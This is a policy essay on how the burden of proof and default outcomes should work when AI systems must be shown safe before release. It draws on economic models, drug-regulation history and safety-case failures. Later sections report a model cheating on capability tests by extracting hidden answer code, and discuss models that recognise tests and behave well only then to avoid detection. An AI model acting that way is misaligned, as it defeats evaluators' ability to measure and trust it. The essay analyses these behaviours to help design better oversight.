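| Refusal | The test fails one safe system in five | $420m | A failed application |
| No application | One in ten developers of safe systems stays away | $210m | Nothing |
| Delay | Testing takes three months of a model's one-year life | $525m | A late approval |

A developer that loses $2bn to a refusal, or $500m to a delay, will complain loudly. A regulator will hear least about the applications that developers never submit, because nobody complains about a project that was never started. Economic models are most useful for predicting these missing applications.

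### Deterring harm and discouraging useful work

*Burden of Proof* analyzes how the standard of proof changes what people do before they get to court, whereas lawyers usually ask how sure a court should be that a defendant did wrong. If a court needs less evidence to impose a fine, some people who would have done harm decide not to, but some others abandon harmless plans because they fear a mistaken fine. Kaplow calls this second effect chilling. The best standard balances the two effects, so it depends on how many people of each type are close to changing their minds and on what their actions are worth to society. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) models this trade-off formally and notes that previous work had left chilling out.

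Approving a drug or licensing a power plant is somewhat different, because the decision directly permits or prohibits a future activity. For these cases, *Burden of Proof* uses much the same calculation that produced the 80% approval threshold. But drug companies also base their research spending on how hard approval will be, so the best threshold must take that effect into account too. AI developers are in the same position, since they spend heavily on a system long before a verifier judges it.

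In the running case, suppose the test passes 80% of safe systems and 5% of unsafe ones, and a new requirement drives some developers away without changing those pass rates. Losing a safe project costs society 0.8 × $3bn = $2.4bn. Losing an unsafe one saves only 0.05 × $12bn = $600m, because the test would probably have caught it anyway. To be worthwhile, the requirement must therefore drive away more than four unsafe projects for every safe one. Without any test, driving away one unsafe project would make up for losing four safe ones. A better test thus weakens the case for requirements that only discourage developers from applying.

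Deterrence also makes a regulator's record hard to interpret. *Burden of Proof* points out that if a law deterred everyone who would do harm, everyone found liable would be innocent. Similarly, if a proof-of-safety requirement deterred developers from submitting any unsafe system, every refusal would be a false refusal. The regulator's record would show no dangerous systems blocked, even though the rule prevented $12bn of harm each time a developer abandoned one.

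### Which developers will apply

*Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, by Hossain, Chen and Chen, models a company's decision to apply for regulatory approval. The company knows how effective its product is, but the regulator knows only how effectiveness varies across products. The regulator announces a p-value threshold, the highest chance it will accept that a product no better than existing ones would do at least as well in the trial by luck. The company then decides whether to apply and how many patients to test. If it applies, it pays a fixed cost plus a cost per patient, and it earns revenue only if the regulator approves. For AI, safety replaces effectiveness and test runs replace patients.

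Better products are more likely to pass, so if applying is worthwhile for one company, it is worthwhile for any company with a better product and the same costs and revenue. The level of effectiveness above which companies apply is called the participation threshold. It falls when the regulator accepts weaker evidence.

At what the paper calls the critical p-value, the participation threshold equals the effectiveness of existing products. If the regulator sets a stricter p-value, developers never submit some products that are better than existing ones, and if it sets a more lenient one, they submit some that are worse.

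The critical p-value comes from a version of the previous section's cost-to-profit rule, which gives 0.5% in the running case. The rule uses the cost of the smallest trial allowed, because testing more patients does not improve the chance of passing for a product that is only as good as existing ones.

Hossain and colleagues prove that the regulator should never set a standard stricter than the critical p-value. At that threshold, developers with bad products already don't apply, so a stricter standard prevents no false approvals and only reduces the number of good products approved. This holds whatever the share of good products and however much the regulator dislikes false approvals. The best standard may well be more lenient than the critical p-value.

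That result holds only if companies know how good their products are. When they are unsure, setting the limit below the critical value can prevent false approvals, which is why the previous section arrived at 0.1% instead of 0.5%. The lower limit still drives away some safe systems, starting with those that are only just safe enough and those that would earn little.

#### Refusal rates can mislead

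Hossain and colleagues show that a regulator can refuse more good applicants when it becomes more lenient, so the number it refuses is not a reliable measure of the harm it does to them.

Suppose 100 clearly safe systems apply and 95 pass. The regulator then relaxes its standard, so 97 of them pass, and developers also submit 100 borderline but safe systems, 60 of which pass. The refusal rate for safe applicants rises from 5% to 21.5%, even though the number of safe systems approved rises from 95 to 157.

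In the paper's simulations, existing products work 50% of the time. If new products work 53% of the time on average, many are only slightly better than existing ones, and the refusal rate for good applicants rises as the regulator relaxes its standard. If new products average 62%, the refusal rate rises and then falls, and at 67% it falls throughout. A regulator should therefore track how many safe systems reach the public and be cautious about relying on its refusal rate.

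#### The drug data

Hossain and colleagues also estimate the critical p-value for three classes of drugs, using public figures they describe as rough. The median fixed cost is $648m for cancer drugs, $141m for heart drugs and $886m for vaccines. For drugs with roughly the median revenue in their class, the critical value is about 5%, the cut-off regulators commonly use. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5bn, it is between 10% and 20%, so a 5% standard would keep some effective drugs like it off the market. The researchers are particularly concerned about treatments for rare diseases and cheap medicines. They also suggest that regulators who want lower drug prices should accept weaker evidence, since lower prices leave less revenue to pay for trials.

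The match with the 5% cut-off is weaker than it looks. The fixed costs include research and development, much of which a company has already spent by the time it decides whether to seek approval. Bates and colleagues assumed that a bluffer would spend only $50m on trials, which would make the critical value for a $5bn drug 1%. The FDA also typically expects two successful trials, and a useless drug would pass both far less than 5% of the time. The exercise compares costs with revenues and does not count the drugs that companies abandoned, so it doesn't test whether the model correctly predicts which companies will decide not to seek approval.

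### A useful system that earns too little

Suppose a small company has built a safe system that helps clinics translate medical instructions. Releasing it would earn the company $8m and be worth another $100m to the public. Testing costs $10m, and the system has an 80% chance of passing.

The company expects to earn 0.8 × $8m = $6.4m from applying, which is $3.6m less than the $10m cost of the test, so it does not submit the system. Society loses an expected 0.8 × $108m − $10m = $76.4m. Making the test more accurate would not help, because the company would lose money even if it were certain to pass.

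The same costs barely affect the $2bn product. With an 80% chance of passing, its developer expects to earn $1.6bn, and the $10m test costs about 0.6% of that. The developer would still apply if the chance of passing were only 1%.

*Burden of Proof* notes in passing that when applying costs money, only people with enough to gain will apply. In its model, a harmless act benefits only the person who does it, so the acts lost are the least valuable. This assumption is false for the translation system, whose developer receives $8m of a $108m benefit. The safe AI systems most at risk of being held back are those that earn little for their developers, including free and openly shared systems that may be very useful to other people.

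One remedy is for the government to pay part of the cost of testing. A grant of just over $3.6m would make it worthwhile for the translation company to apply. It would not attract bluffers, because a developer paying $6.4m to win $8m needs at least an 80% chance of passing to break even. If the test passed 5% of unsafe systems, the government could cut the developer's cost to $400,000 before bluffing became profitable. A similar discount for a $2bn product would make bluffing more attractive.

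A product that earns little can still be dangerous. Suppose 30% of such systems are unsafe, their developers can't tell which, and an unsafe one would do $12bn of damage. If an easier test passes 5% of unsafe systems, the expected harm is $180m per system, which exceeds the expected benefit of about $60m from the safe ones. The government should therefore subsidise the full test rather than offer small developers an easier one.

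### What happened to new drugs after 1962

The best-known attempt to measure what a burden of proof keeps off the market concerns the 1962 amendments to US drug law. Since 1938, companies had needed to show that new drugs were safe, but they could sell a drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required proof that drugs worked and barred companies from selling a drug until the FDA approved it, so a drug could no longer go on sale just because the agency had not objected.

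In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman reported that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the amendments. He used the size of the drug market to estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed nearly all of the fall to them. He found little sign that the later drugs were more effective than the earlier ones, and concluded that the amendments had left consumers worse off.

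Critics pointed out that the decline had started before 1962. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain, which did not yet require companies to prove that drugs worked. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) found that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell in both countries, but more steeply in the United States, and attributed part of the difference to regulation. Other critics objected that counting new drugs gives a minor variant the same weight as a breakthrough.

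The comparison with Britain makes it likely that the amendments held back some drugs, though fewer than Peltzman thought. It is less relevant to AI rules than people sometimes assume. Companies already had to show that drugs were safe before 1962, so the fall in new drugs reflects the cost of proving that drugs worked and of waiting for approval. A proof-of-safety requirement for AI would not require developers to show that a system is useful.

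The dispute does suggest that a government should collect data before an AI rule takes effect. The number of AI releases changes quickly for reasons unrelated to regulation, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be a poor measure of the rule's effect. If developers had to file a short notice whenever they began a large project, a regulator could later count how many they dropped and ask why.

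### When a threshold becomes a ban

Some thresholds hold back every safe system because no available test can give enough confidence to meet them. As noted earlier, if the best test passes all safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones, a pass gives only 92% confidence that a system is safe, so a 95% threshold acts as a ban. If the verifier instead approved the systems that pass, society would gain an average of 0.7 × $3bn − 0.06 × $12bn = $1.38bn per system, all of which is lost under the 95% threshold.

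Raising the threshold from 92% to 93% cuts society's gain from the full $1.38bn to zero. A drafter who sets the threshold slightly higher for extra caution, without checking what the tests can show, may therefore be imposing a ban.

A second test could help if it made different mistakes. Two independent tests that each pass 20% of unsafe systems would together pass 4%, which raises confidence to 98%. If both tests missed the same unsafe systems, the second would add nothing.

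The strictest thresholds are far out of reach. To meet the 99.999% threshold implied by the tightest ceilings in Wasil and colleagues, a test could pass only about one in 43,000 unsafe systems. Confirming that accuracy would require nearly 130,000 deliberately unsafe systems.

#### The objection that nobody can prove safety

Critics can argue that requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban, because no developer can now prove that an advanced system is safe. Miotti and Anthropic have both largely conceded that such proof is not yet possible.

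The best reply is that a ban is sometimes the right policy. *Burden of Proof* argues that in decisions about future conduct, weaker evidence of danger is enough to justify a prohibition when the possible harm is greater. For example, an examiner should be much surer that a driver is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous cargo than before granting an ordinary licence.

In the running case, the test above passes 700 safe systems for every 60 unsafe ones, or 11.7 to 1. A safe release brings $3bn in benefits, so approving the systems that pass is worthwhile if an unsafe release does less than 11.7 × $3bn = $35bn of harm. If the harm is $12bn, the ban is a mistake. If it is $3 trillion, the ban is clearly right, because approving those systems would produce $2.1bn in benefits and $180bn in harm per system tested.

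Whether the ban is justified also depends on the share of systems that are safe. If 99% were safe, the ban would be justified only for harms above about $1.5 trillion. People who disagree about whether to ban a type of AI system may therefore be disagreeing about the size of the harm or the share of safe systems, and arguing about who bears the burden of proof will not settle either question.

These figures assume that a refused system stays off the market. *Burden of Proof* makes the same assumption and explains where it fails. A utility would struggle to run an unlicensed nuclear plant in secret, but people often sell prohibited drugs. Similarly, a ban on an AI model is easier to enforce when customers can reach it only through its developer's servers than when its weights are available to download.

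One advantage of an unreachable threshold over a flat ban is that it rewards better tests. In the running case, a developer that could barely reach 95% would expect to earn $1.47bn per system, so it might spend hundreds of millions of dollars to find a suitable test. But its rivals could use the test without paying for the research, so each developer might wait for another to go first. Public funding for research on tests would reduce this problem.

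### Granting permission in stages

Staged permission lets a developer release a system more widely as evidence of its safety grows, so a safe system with promising but incomplete evidence can get a limited release instead of being refused. But the chance of an early release can also tempt developers to bluff. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to set the stages so that bluffing is still unprofitable.

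Their scheme builds on e-values, scores that average at most 1 for an unsafe system. The verifier updates the score as results arrive, keeping this average at most 1 no matter when the developer stops. An unsafe system's chance of ever reaching a given score is then at most 1 divided by that score, or at most 1 in 10 for a score of 10. To find the most that a bluffer can expect from each stage, the verifier divides what the stage is worth by the score it requires. Bluffing is unprofitable if these amounts add up to no more than the developer's initial outlay.

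In the running case, the verifier could divide the $2bn like this:

| Score required | Additional earnings allowed | Chance that an unsafe system gets there | Most a bluffer can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20m | 10% | $2m |
| 100 | $480m | 1% | $4.8m |
| 1,000 | $1.5bn | 0.1% | $1.5m |
| Total | $2bn | | $8.3m |

A bluffer who pays $10m for testing expects to get back at most $8.3m. A single release worth $2bn at a score of 200 also deters bluffing, but barely, because the bluffer can expect to get back up to $10m, the full cost of testing.

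For the developer of a safe system, the two schemes differ mainly in timing. Suppose the system's score grows tenfold every two months. Under the staged scheme, the developer can start a small release after two months and a larger one after four, and gets full permission after six. Under the single-release scheme, the developer waits more than four and a half months and then gets full permission. The staged scheme therefore lets some users have the system much sooner but delays most of the earnings.

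The verifier could shorten that delay by using the $1.7m left over. Full permission could then come at a score of about 470, which the safe system would reach after a little over five months. The scores required for the early stages are harder to lower, because early permission is so valuable to bluffers. Allowing a dollar of earnings at a score of 10 weakens deterrence 100 times as much as allowing it at 1,000. The first stage in the table provides only 1% of the developer's earnings but about a quarter of what a bluffer can expect to earn.

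Stages also help when tests are weak. If a test passes every safe system and 20% of unsafe ones, a pass gives a score of 5, far below the 200 needed for full permission. But the verifier could still allow a release worth up to $50m without attracting bluffers. Passing four independent tests of the same quality would give a score of 625, enough for full permission.

#### What the scheme leaves out

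Chugg and colleagues assume the developer pays the whole cost at the start. The company with the $8m translation system would therefore still not apply, because it would have to spend $10m before earning anything. It would apply if it could buy $1m of testing for a first stage worth $8m, assuming it still had an 80% chance of passing. The score required for that stage would have to be at least 8, so that a bluffer could not expect to earn more than the $1m it paid.

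The models also assume that the verifier cannot withdraw permission after granting it, even if later evidence is bad. An AI verifier should be able to withdraw permission, because doing so only makes bluffing less attractive. The verifier can shut down a hosted model, though it can't recall downloaded weights.

### Learning from a limited release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give another reason to release a system in stages. A small release can reveal harms that nobody knew about. In their model, neither the developer nor the regulator knows how much harm a system will do to other people. The developer can first release it to a limited number of users, and the release is more likely to reveal useful information if more people use the system.

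Under the best policy, the regulator allows full release immediately if the expected harm is small. Otherwise it limits the first release and uses the results to decide whether to allow wider use or withdraw the system. The first group of users should be larger when the information from this release is more valuable, and smaller when each additional user adds more expected harm.

In the running case, releasing an untested system to everyone loses an average of $1.5bn. If benefits and harms are proportional to the number of users, releasing it to 1% of them loses an average of only $15m. If this limited release revealed for certain whether the system was safe, society could then gain nearly all of the $2.1bn that safe systems are worth. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a developer voluntarily limiting access.

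They argue that a regulator has to impose such limits because developers tend to be optimistic. A tax equal to the harm a system causes would work if everyone agreed about the risks. But suppose society thinks a system is 70% likely to be safe and its developer thinks 95%. Even if the developer expects to pay for all $14bn of harm to others, it calculates that release is worth $2bn − 0.05 × $14bn = $1.3bn and goes ahead, although society expects to lose $1.5bn.

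Every outcome in the model is evaluated using society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the same policy will hold back safe systems, and this will count as a success in the model. A drafter therefore can't use the model to work out how to guard against an overcautious regulator.

A limited release also has fixed costs, which the model leaves out for simplicity. Guerreiro and colleagues note that with these costs included, developers would neither test nor release some systems, as happened with the translation system.

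#### The effect on what developers build

An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), also lets developers choose how novel their systems are. More novel systems are more useful, but their harms are harder to predict. The regulator would like to refuse any system that is more novel than is best for society, but developers will not believe this threat, because once a developer has paid to build such a system, the regulator does better by testing it and releasing it if the results are good. Developers may therefore build systems that are too risky. The 2026 version leaves out this choice, which is why it can claim that its policy is the best possible.

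The earlier version also finds that the best policy for society can involve more novel systems than developers would build without regulation, because novel systems are less dangerous to try when they can be tested first and withdrawn if necessary. A proof-of-safety requirement with a good trial stage might therefore encourage some innovation, though the paper shows only that this is possible.

### Harms that spread beyond a stage

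These gains from limited releases depend on keeping the harm limited too. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that harm to others is proportional to the number of users. This is reasonable for bad medical advice or faulty code, since a release to 1% of users would cause roughly 1% of the harm. The assumption is wrong for a system that helps one user make a biological weapon, escapes its developer's control, or has its weights stolen during the trial.

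The staged scheme and the single release perform very differently if the harm can't be contained. The table gives the highest expected harm from an unsafe system whose developer applies:

| Scheme | Harm is proportional to earnings | Any release can cause the full $12bn |
|---|---|---|
| Releases at scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 | $50m | $1.2bn |
| Single release at a score of 200 | $60m | $60m |

When harm is proportional to earnings, the staged scheme is slightly safer. When any release can cause the full harm, the staged scheme is 20 times as dangerous, because an unsafe system has up to a 10% chance of reaching the first stage. Deterring bluffers doesn't remove this risk, since a developer may honestly believe that its unsafe system is safe.

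Guerreiro and colleagues consider the extreme case in which the regulator can't reverse the first release. A trial then has no value, and the regulator should allow the release only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. In the running case, an untested system's expected harms exceed its expected benefits by $1.5bn, so the regulator should forbid its release.

A drafter can deal with this by setting different requirements for different harms. Before even the smallest release, the developer should have to meet the full approval threshold for harms that could spread beyond the trial, such as help with weapons. The developer could then use the release stages to gather evidence about harms that stay with the users, such as bad advice.

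A small trial can miss rare harms, even those that stay with the users. If 10,000 people use a system and none suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. With 100 million users, that rate would mean serious harm to 30,000 people. The verifier therefore has to keep monitoring the system after each expansion and be able to undo that expansion.

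## Allowing for a verifier that cannot fully interpret the evidence

The models so far assume that the verifier understands whatever a developer submits, and at no cost. Neither assumption is realistic for a frontier model. Dropping them only slightly weakens the case for making developers produce the evidence, at least while many systems are unsafe. It matters much more for the default outcome, because the verifier must now decide what to do with evidence it cannot understand.

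### The cost of reading

In the running case, the cost rule gave the burden of proof to the developer because its evidence costs an average of $7m per system and the regulator's costs $12m. Suppose the verifier must also spend $k million checking each submission. Only developers of safe systems submit anything in that model, so the average cost becomes $0.7 × (10 + k) million. Once k is above about 7.1, this exceeds $12m and the developer loses its advantage. A check could easily cost that much if the verifier has to rerun the main tests and learn how an unfamiliar system works.

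That comparison favours the regulator in two ways. First, it assumes that nobody has to read the regulator's evidence. If a judge must approve each refusal, as in Anthropic's draft bill, and reading costs the judge the same amount, the break-even point rises to $12.5m. Second, it assumes that the regulator never has to test blind. If the regulator had to spend $40m on every system, the developers' evidence would still be cheaper until checking cost $30m per system, even if every developer applied.

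Either way, these sums are tiny compared with the cost of mistakes. A verifier that saves $7m by reading less carefully loses money if, as a result, it fails to understand one more submission in a hundred.

### Accepting or refusing what the verifier cannot follow

Suppose every submission is perfectly accurate and the verifier understands each one with probability r. When it understands them, it approves the safe systems and refuses the unsafe ones, which is worth $2.1bn per submission. When it doesn't, it can refuse by default or accept by default, as happened under US drug law before 1962 if the FDA didn't object in time.

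An untested release loses an average of $1.5bn, so acceptance by default is worth 2.1r − 1.5(1 − r) = 3.6r − 1.5, in billions of dollars. Refusal by default is worth 2.1r. The table compares them for a class of systems that is 70% safe and one that is 95% safe:

| Submissions understood | 70% safe: accept | 70% safe: refuse | 95% safe: accept | 95% safe: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −$0.60bn | $0.53bn | $2.40bn | $0.71bn |
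| 42% | $0 | $0.88bn | $2.50bn | $1.19bn |
| 75% | $1.20bn | $1.58bn | $2.70bn | $2.14bn |
| 100% | $2.10bn | $2.10bn | $2.85bn | $2.85bn |

When 70% of systems are safe, a verifier that approves submissions it cannot understand does worse than a flat ban unless it understands at least 42% of all submissions, and refusing the ones it cannot understand is never worse than approving them. When 95% of systems are safe, the opposite is true, and approving them is never worse than refusing them. The better default changes at 80%, the approval threshold, because a submission the verifier cannot understand does not change its initial belief about how likely the system is to be safe.

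The best argument so far for putting the burden of proof on developers was that they would fail to prove a true case only 5% of the time, against 50% for an underfunded regulator. This advantage shrinks if the verifier must also understand the developer's proof and refuses approval when it doesn't. If 70% of systems are safe, putting the burden on developers is still better as long as the verifier understands at least 15% of submissions. If 95% are safe, the verifier must understand at least 94%. A drafter who expects most systems in some class to be safe should therefore hesitate to demand proof that the verifier will struggle to understand.

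When the verifier cannot follow a submission, its decision should depend on the share of safe systems among such submissions, which may be much lower than the share among all submissions. Suppose 90 of 100 systems are safe, and the verifier fails to understand a fifth of the submissions for safe systems and four fifths of those for unsafe ones. It then fails to understand 18 submissions for safe systems and 8 for unsafe ones. Only 69% of these systems are safe, so it should refuse them all, even though it should accept a system if it knew only that 90% of all systems are safe.

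Acceptance by default also encourages bluffing. The verifier approves an unsafe system whenever it doesn't understand the submission, so the false-approval rate is 1 − r. Under the cost-to-profit rule, developers of unsafe systems refrain from submitting only if that rate is below 0.5%, so the verifier must understand more than 99.5% of submissions.

But the two defaults give developers almost the same incentive to build safe systems. Under acceptance by default, a safe system earns $2bn and an unsafe one earns (1 − r) × $2bn. Under refusal by default, a safe system earns r × $2bn and an unsafe one earns nothing. Either way, making the system safe adds r × $2bn to earnings, before the $10m cost of evidence. A developer would pay for a $1.2bn safety programme only if it expected the verifier to understand more than 60% of submissions.

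### Developers will choose how clear to be

A developer can influence r because it designs the system and writes the safety case. Under acceptance by default, lowering r from 90% to 50% is worth $800m to the developer of an unsafe system. Under refusal by default, each percentage point added to r is worth $20m to the developer of a safe system, which gives that developer a good reason to write clearly.

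In that simple calculation, only developers of unsafe systems benefit from confusing the verifier. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) shows that developers of safe systems may want to do it too. In its model, a designer secretly chooses whether to make a product good or bad, and whether to make it simpler or more complex. The designer earns more if a bad product is accepted than if a good one is, much as an AI developer saves money by skimping on safety. A consumer sees how complex the product is, but not whether the designer made it that way on purpose. The consumer then gets a verdict on its quality, which is wrong more often for complex products and is no better than a coin toss for the most complex ones.

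The consumer accepts the product if it is likely enough to be good. The formula for "likely enough" is the same as the one for the approval threshold, so in the running case it gives 80%. Suppose a verifier misreads clear submissions 10% of the time and obscure ones 40% of the time. The chance of approval then depends on what it believed beforehand:

| Verifier's starting belief that the system is safe | System | Approved if the submission is clear | Approved if it is obscure |
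|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Safe | 90% | 100% |
| 90% | Unsafe | 10% | 100% |
| 70% | Safe | 90% | 0% |
| 70% | Unsafe | 10% | 0% |

If the verifier starts out 90% sure that a system is safe, even an unfavourable reading of an obscure submission leaves it 86% sure, so it approves the system either way. Every developer therefore prefers to make an obscure submission. The developer of a safe system does so to avoid the 10% chance that the verifier misreads a clear one. This obscurity costs society $810m per submission, because the verifier stops catching unsafe systems.

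If the verifier is initially 70% sure that a system is safe, even a favourable reading of an obscure submission leaves it only 78% sure, so it refuses approval. Every developer therefore writes clearly, so a clear submission does not prove that a system is safe. Developers with unsafe systems write clearly too because there is a 10% chance that the verifier will misread the evidence in their favour.

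At intermediate beliefs, designers of good products keep them simple and designers of bad ones make them complex, so complexity is a warning sign. If simplifying a product let the consumer judge it perfectly, designers would make only good, simple products. The problem arises because some errors remain even when a submission is as clear as possible.

Asriyan and colleagues also find that products become worse and more complex when the consumer badly wants them. A government eager to approve AI models, perhaps to keep up with another country, would effectively lower its threshold and could expect the same result.

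As designers' interests move closer to the consumer's, products eventually become both better and more complex, because a trusting consumer checks less. A few trustworthy designers do not change average quality, because the others respond by making more bad products. A verifier should therefore be wary of relaxing its checks on the whole industry because one or two developers have behaved well.

In the model, more competition makes products simpler and better, because a consumer who rejects one can look for another. This is less relevant to AI approval, since a regulator can usually approve several systems instead of choosing among them.

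#### What refusal by default keeps out

Some safe systems remain hard to explain despite their developers' best efforts. Suppose a third of safe systems can only be shown to be safe by an argument that the verifier misreads 40% of the time. A verifier that starts out 70% confident that a system is safe refuses them all, which costs society $700m per submission.

This loss is likely to grow if, as Clymer and colleagues expect, developers move from arguing that systems are incapable of harm to arguing that they can be trusted. An argument that a capable system would never misuse its abilities is harder to interpret than a low score on a test of ability. Refusal by default will therefore keep out more systems that are safe as AI becomes more capable, unless verifiers improve too.

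#### Readers who trust themselves too much

The readers in that model know exactly how often they are wrong, but Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, found in a laboratory experiment that real people don't. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully to a receiver, who then guessed it. The sender earned more from a higher guess, and the receiver earned more from an accurate one. Senders could report the number itself or a string of up to 20 numbers that added up to it.

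In theory, receivers should take a long string of numbers as a sign that the secret number is low, so every sender with a number above 1 should report it simply. In practice, senders used more than five numbers over half the time. They mostly sent short reports when the secret number was 8 or more and long ones when it was 3 or less. Long reports worked because receivers guessed too high when the secret number was low or middling. Receivers kept making this mistake even though they learned the true number after every round.

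Of the receivers, 12.6% were naive about why senders used long reports, and 33.8% overestimated their own arithmetic ability. Jin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the guesses and found that naivety alone could not explain why receivers guessed too high for middling numbers, but naivety and overconfidence together could.

Adding up numbers is very different from judging a safety case, and a regulator's staff would be experts with more time. But overconfidence tends to grow as tasks get harder, and a verifier would rarely get feedback as quickly as people did in the experiment. The experiment suggests that developers could mislead the verifier even if they were required to be truthful.

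Overconfidence also undermines refusal by default, because a verifier can refuse what it doesn't understand only if it knows it doesn't understand it. Suppose a verifier understands 60% of submissions and refuses the rest. This policy is worth $1.26bn to society per submission. If the verifier approves half of the rest because it wrongly thinks it understands them, that value falls by $300m.

### When the developer cannot interpret the evidence either

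The developer has so far been better informed than the verifier. Often it isn't, because nobody yet knows how to interpret the results.

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted the cheating:

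| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. If a rule let developers release only models with a time horizon below 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass on the first reading and fail on the other two, although all three come from the same data.

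A developer that could choose among defensible readings of the evidence would pick the one that suited it. Suppose a test passes every safe system and, on any one reading, 20% of unsafe ones. A pass then gives 92% confidence that a system is safe. If the developer can choose from three readings whose errors are independent, 49% of unsafe systems pass and confidence drops to 83%. If no unsafe system passes on more than one reading, 60% pass and confidence falls just below the 80% threshold.

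The verifier should therefore decide before the test how it will interpret the results. The cautious choice depends on what the developer is trying to prove. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes the model look less capable. That would help a developer arguing that its system is incapable of harm. A verifier judging such an argument should count cheating as success unless the developer can show that the same tricks would not work outside the test.

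METR's own test could not settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol was significantly beyond the state of the art. METR still concluded that it was not, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

#### Faulty questions and models that recognise tests

The questions themselves can be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding ability. At least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. In June, the research group Epoch AI corrected its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, which had errors in 42% of its problems. Faulty checks make a model look less capable than it is, so they too help a developer arguing that its system is incapable of harm. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems in training, which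 raises their scores.

Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* gives the example of a coding assistant that has an even chance of being misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer didn't intend. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tasks, 1,000 tests without a problem would reduce the chance that it is misaligned to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant could recognise tests and behave well only in them, the same results would leave the chance at one half.

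Good results therefore become harder to interpret as models improve. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR says it could become more worried if it saw much less misbehaviour in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

In the running case, suppose 90% of safe systems have a clean record. If 20% of unsafe systems do too, a clean record raises the verifier's confidence that a system is safe from 70% to 91%. If unsafe systems have learned to hide and 90% of them have clean records, confidence stays at 70%. The verifier can approve only if fewer than about 53% of unsafe systems have clean records, and neither it nor the developer knows the actual percentage.

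#### What the burden of proof can still do

Much of the case for putting the burden of proof on developers is that it makes them reveal what they know. If they know no more than the verifier, the verifier learns nothing from their silence. Rules that deter bluffing also have little effect in that case, because a developer that believes its system is safe isn't bluffing.

The prediction about slanted tests still holds. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor doesn't need to know whether the defendant is guilty before designing the investigation. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know whether its system is safe can choose a test that will probably produce a convincing result.

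The default outcome also affects who pays for better science. If the default is refusal, a developer that finds a way to interpret the evidence can earn $2bn from a release that would otherwise be blocked. If the default is acceptance, the developer can already release the system, and better science might only give the verifier a reason to stop it.

### What happened with safety cases elsewhere

Other industries have used safety cases for decades, sometimes with bad results. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start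 to finish".

The Nimrod aircraft's safety case missed the key dangers. *The Nimrod Review* blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which turned the safety case into a box-ticking exercise. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultants charged more than £3m for one version, and that the work diverted resources from managing safety.

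This resembles the verifier that starts out 90% sure. When everybody already expects approval, nobody has much reason to write or read the evidence carefully. The inquiry blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism, so a safety case can be worthless even if nobody sets out to confuse the reader. The Nimrod case also shows that appointing an independent adviser isn't enough. But we can't tell from one disaster whether safety cases do better or worse than other methods on average.

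The engineer Nancy Leveson is a prominent critic of safety cases. According to a 2020 review by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, her *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) suggests that safety cases may do harm even if their cost is ignored. One worry is confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. One participant in a 2014 discussion on the System Safety Mailing List said that, in Leveson's view, regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence when they should be challenging them.

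In the running case, a verifier that adopted the developer's confidence might start out 95% confident that the system is safe, instead of 70%. It would then approve unless it found evidence at least 4.75 times as likely to come from an unsafe system as from a safe one. At 70%, it would have refused unless it found good evidence of safety.

Peter Ladkin, another participant in that discussion, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. One possible answer is that these engineers can check their judgement against well-understood physics and a long record of accidents, neither of which a verifier of frontier AI has.

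Habli and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but they reject some other criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Six years later, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Habli wrote with Feakins and Morgan, made a similar complaint about work on AI safety cases, arguing that it concentrates on the moment of release. Developers test a finished system, find no problem and call it safe. In aerospace, confidence also rests on the engineering decisions made throughout development, not just on test flights that don't crash.

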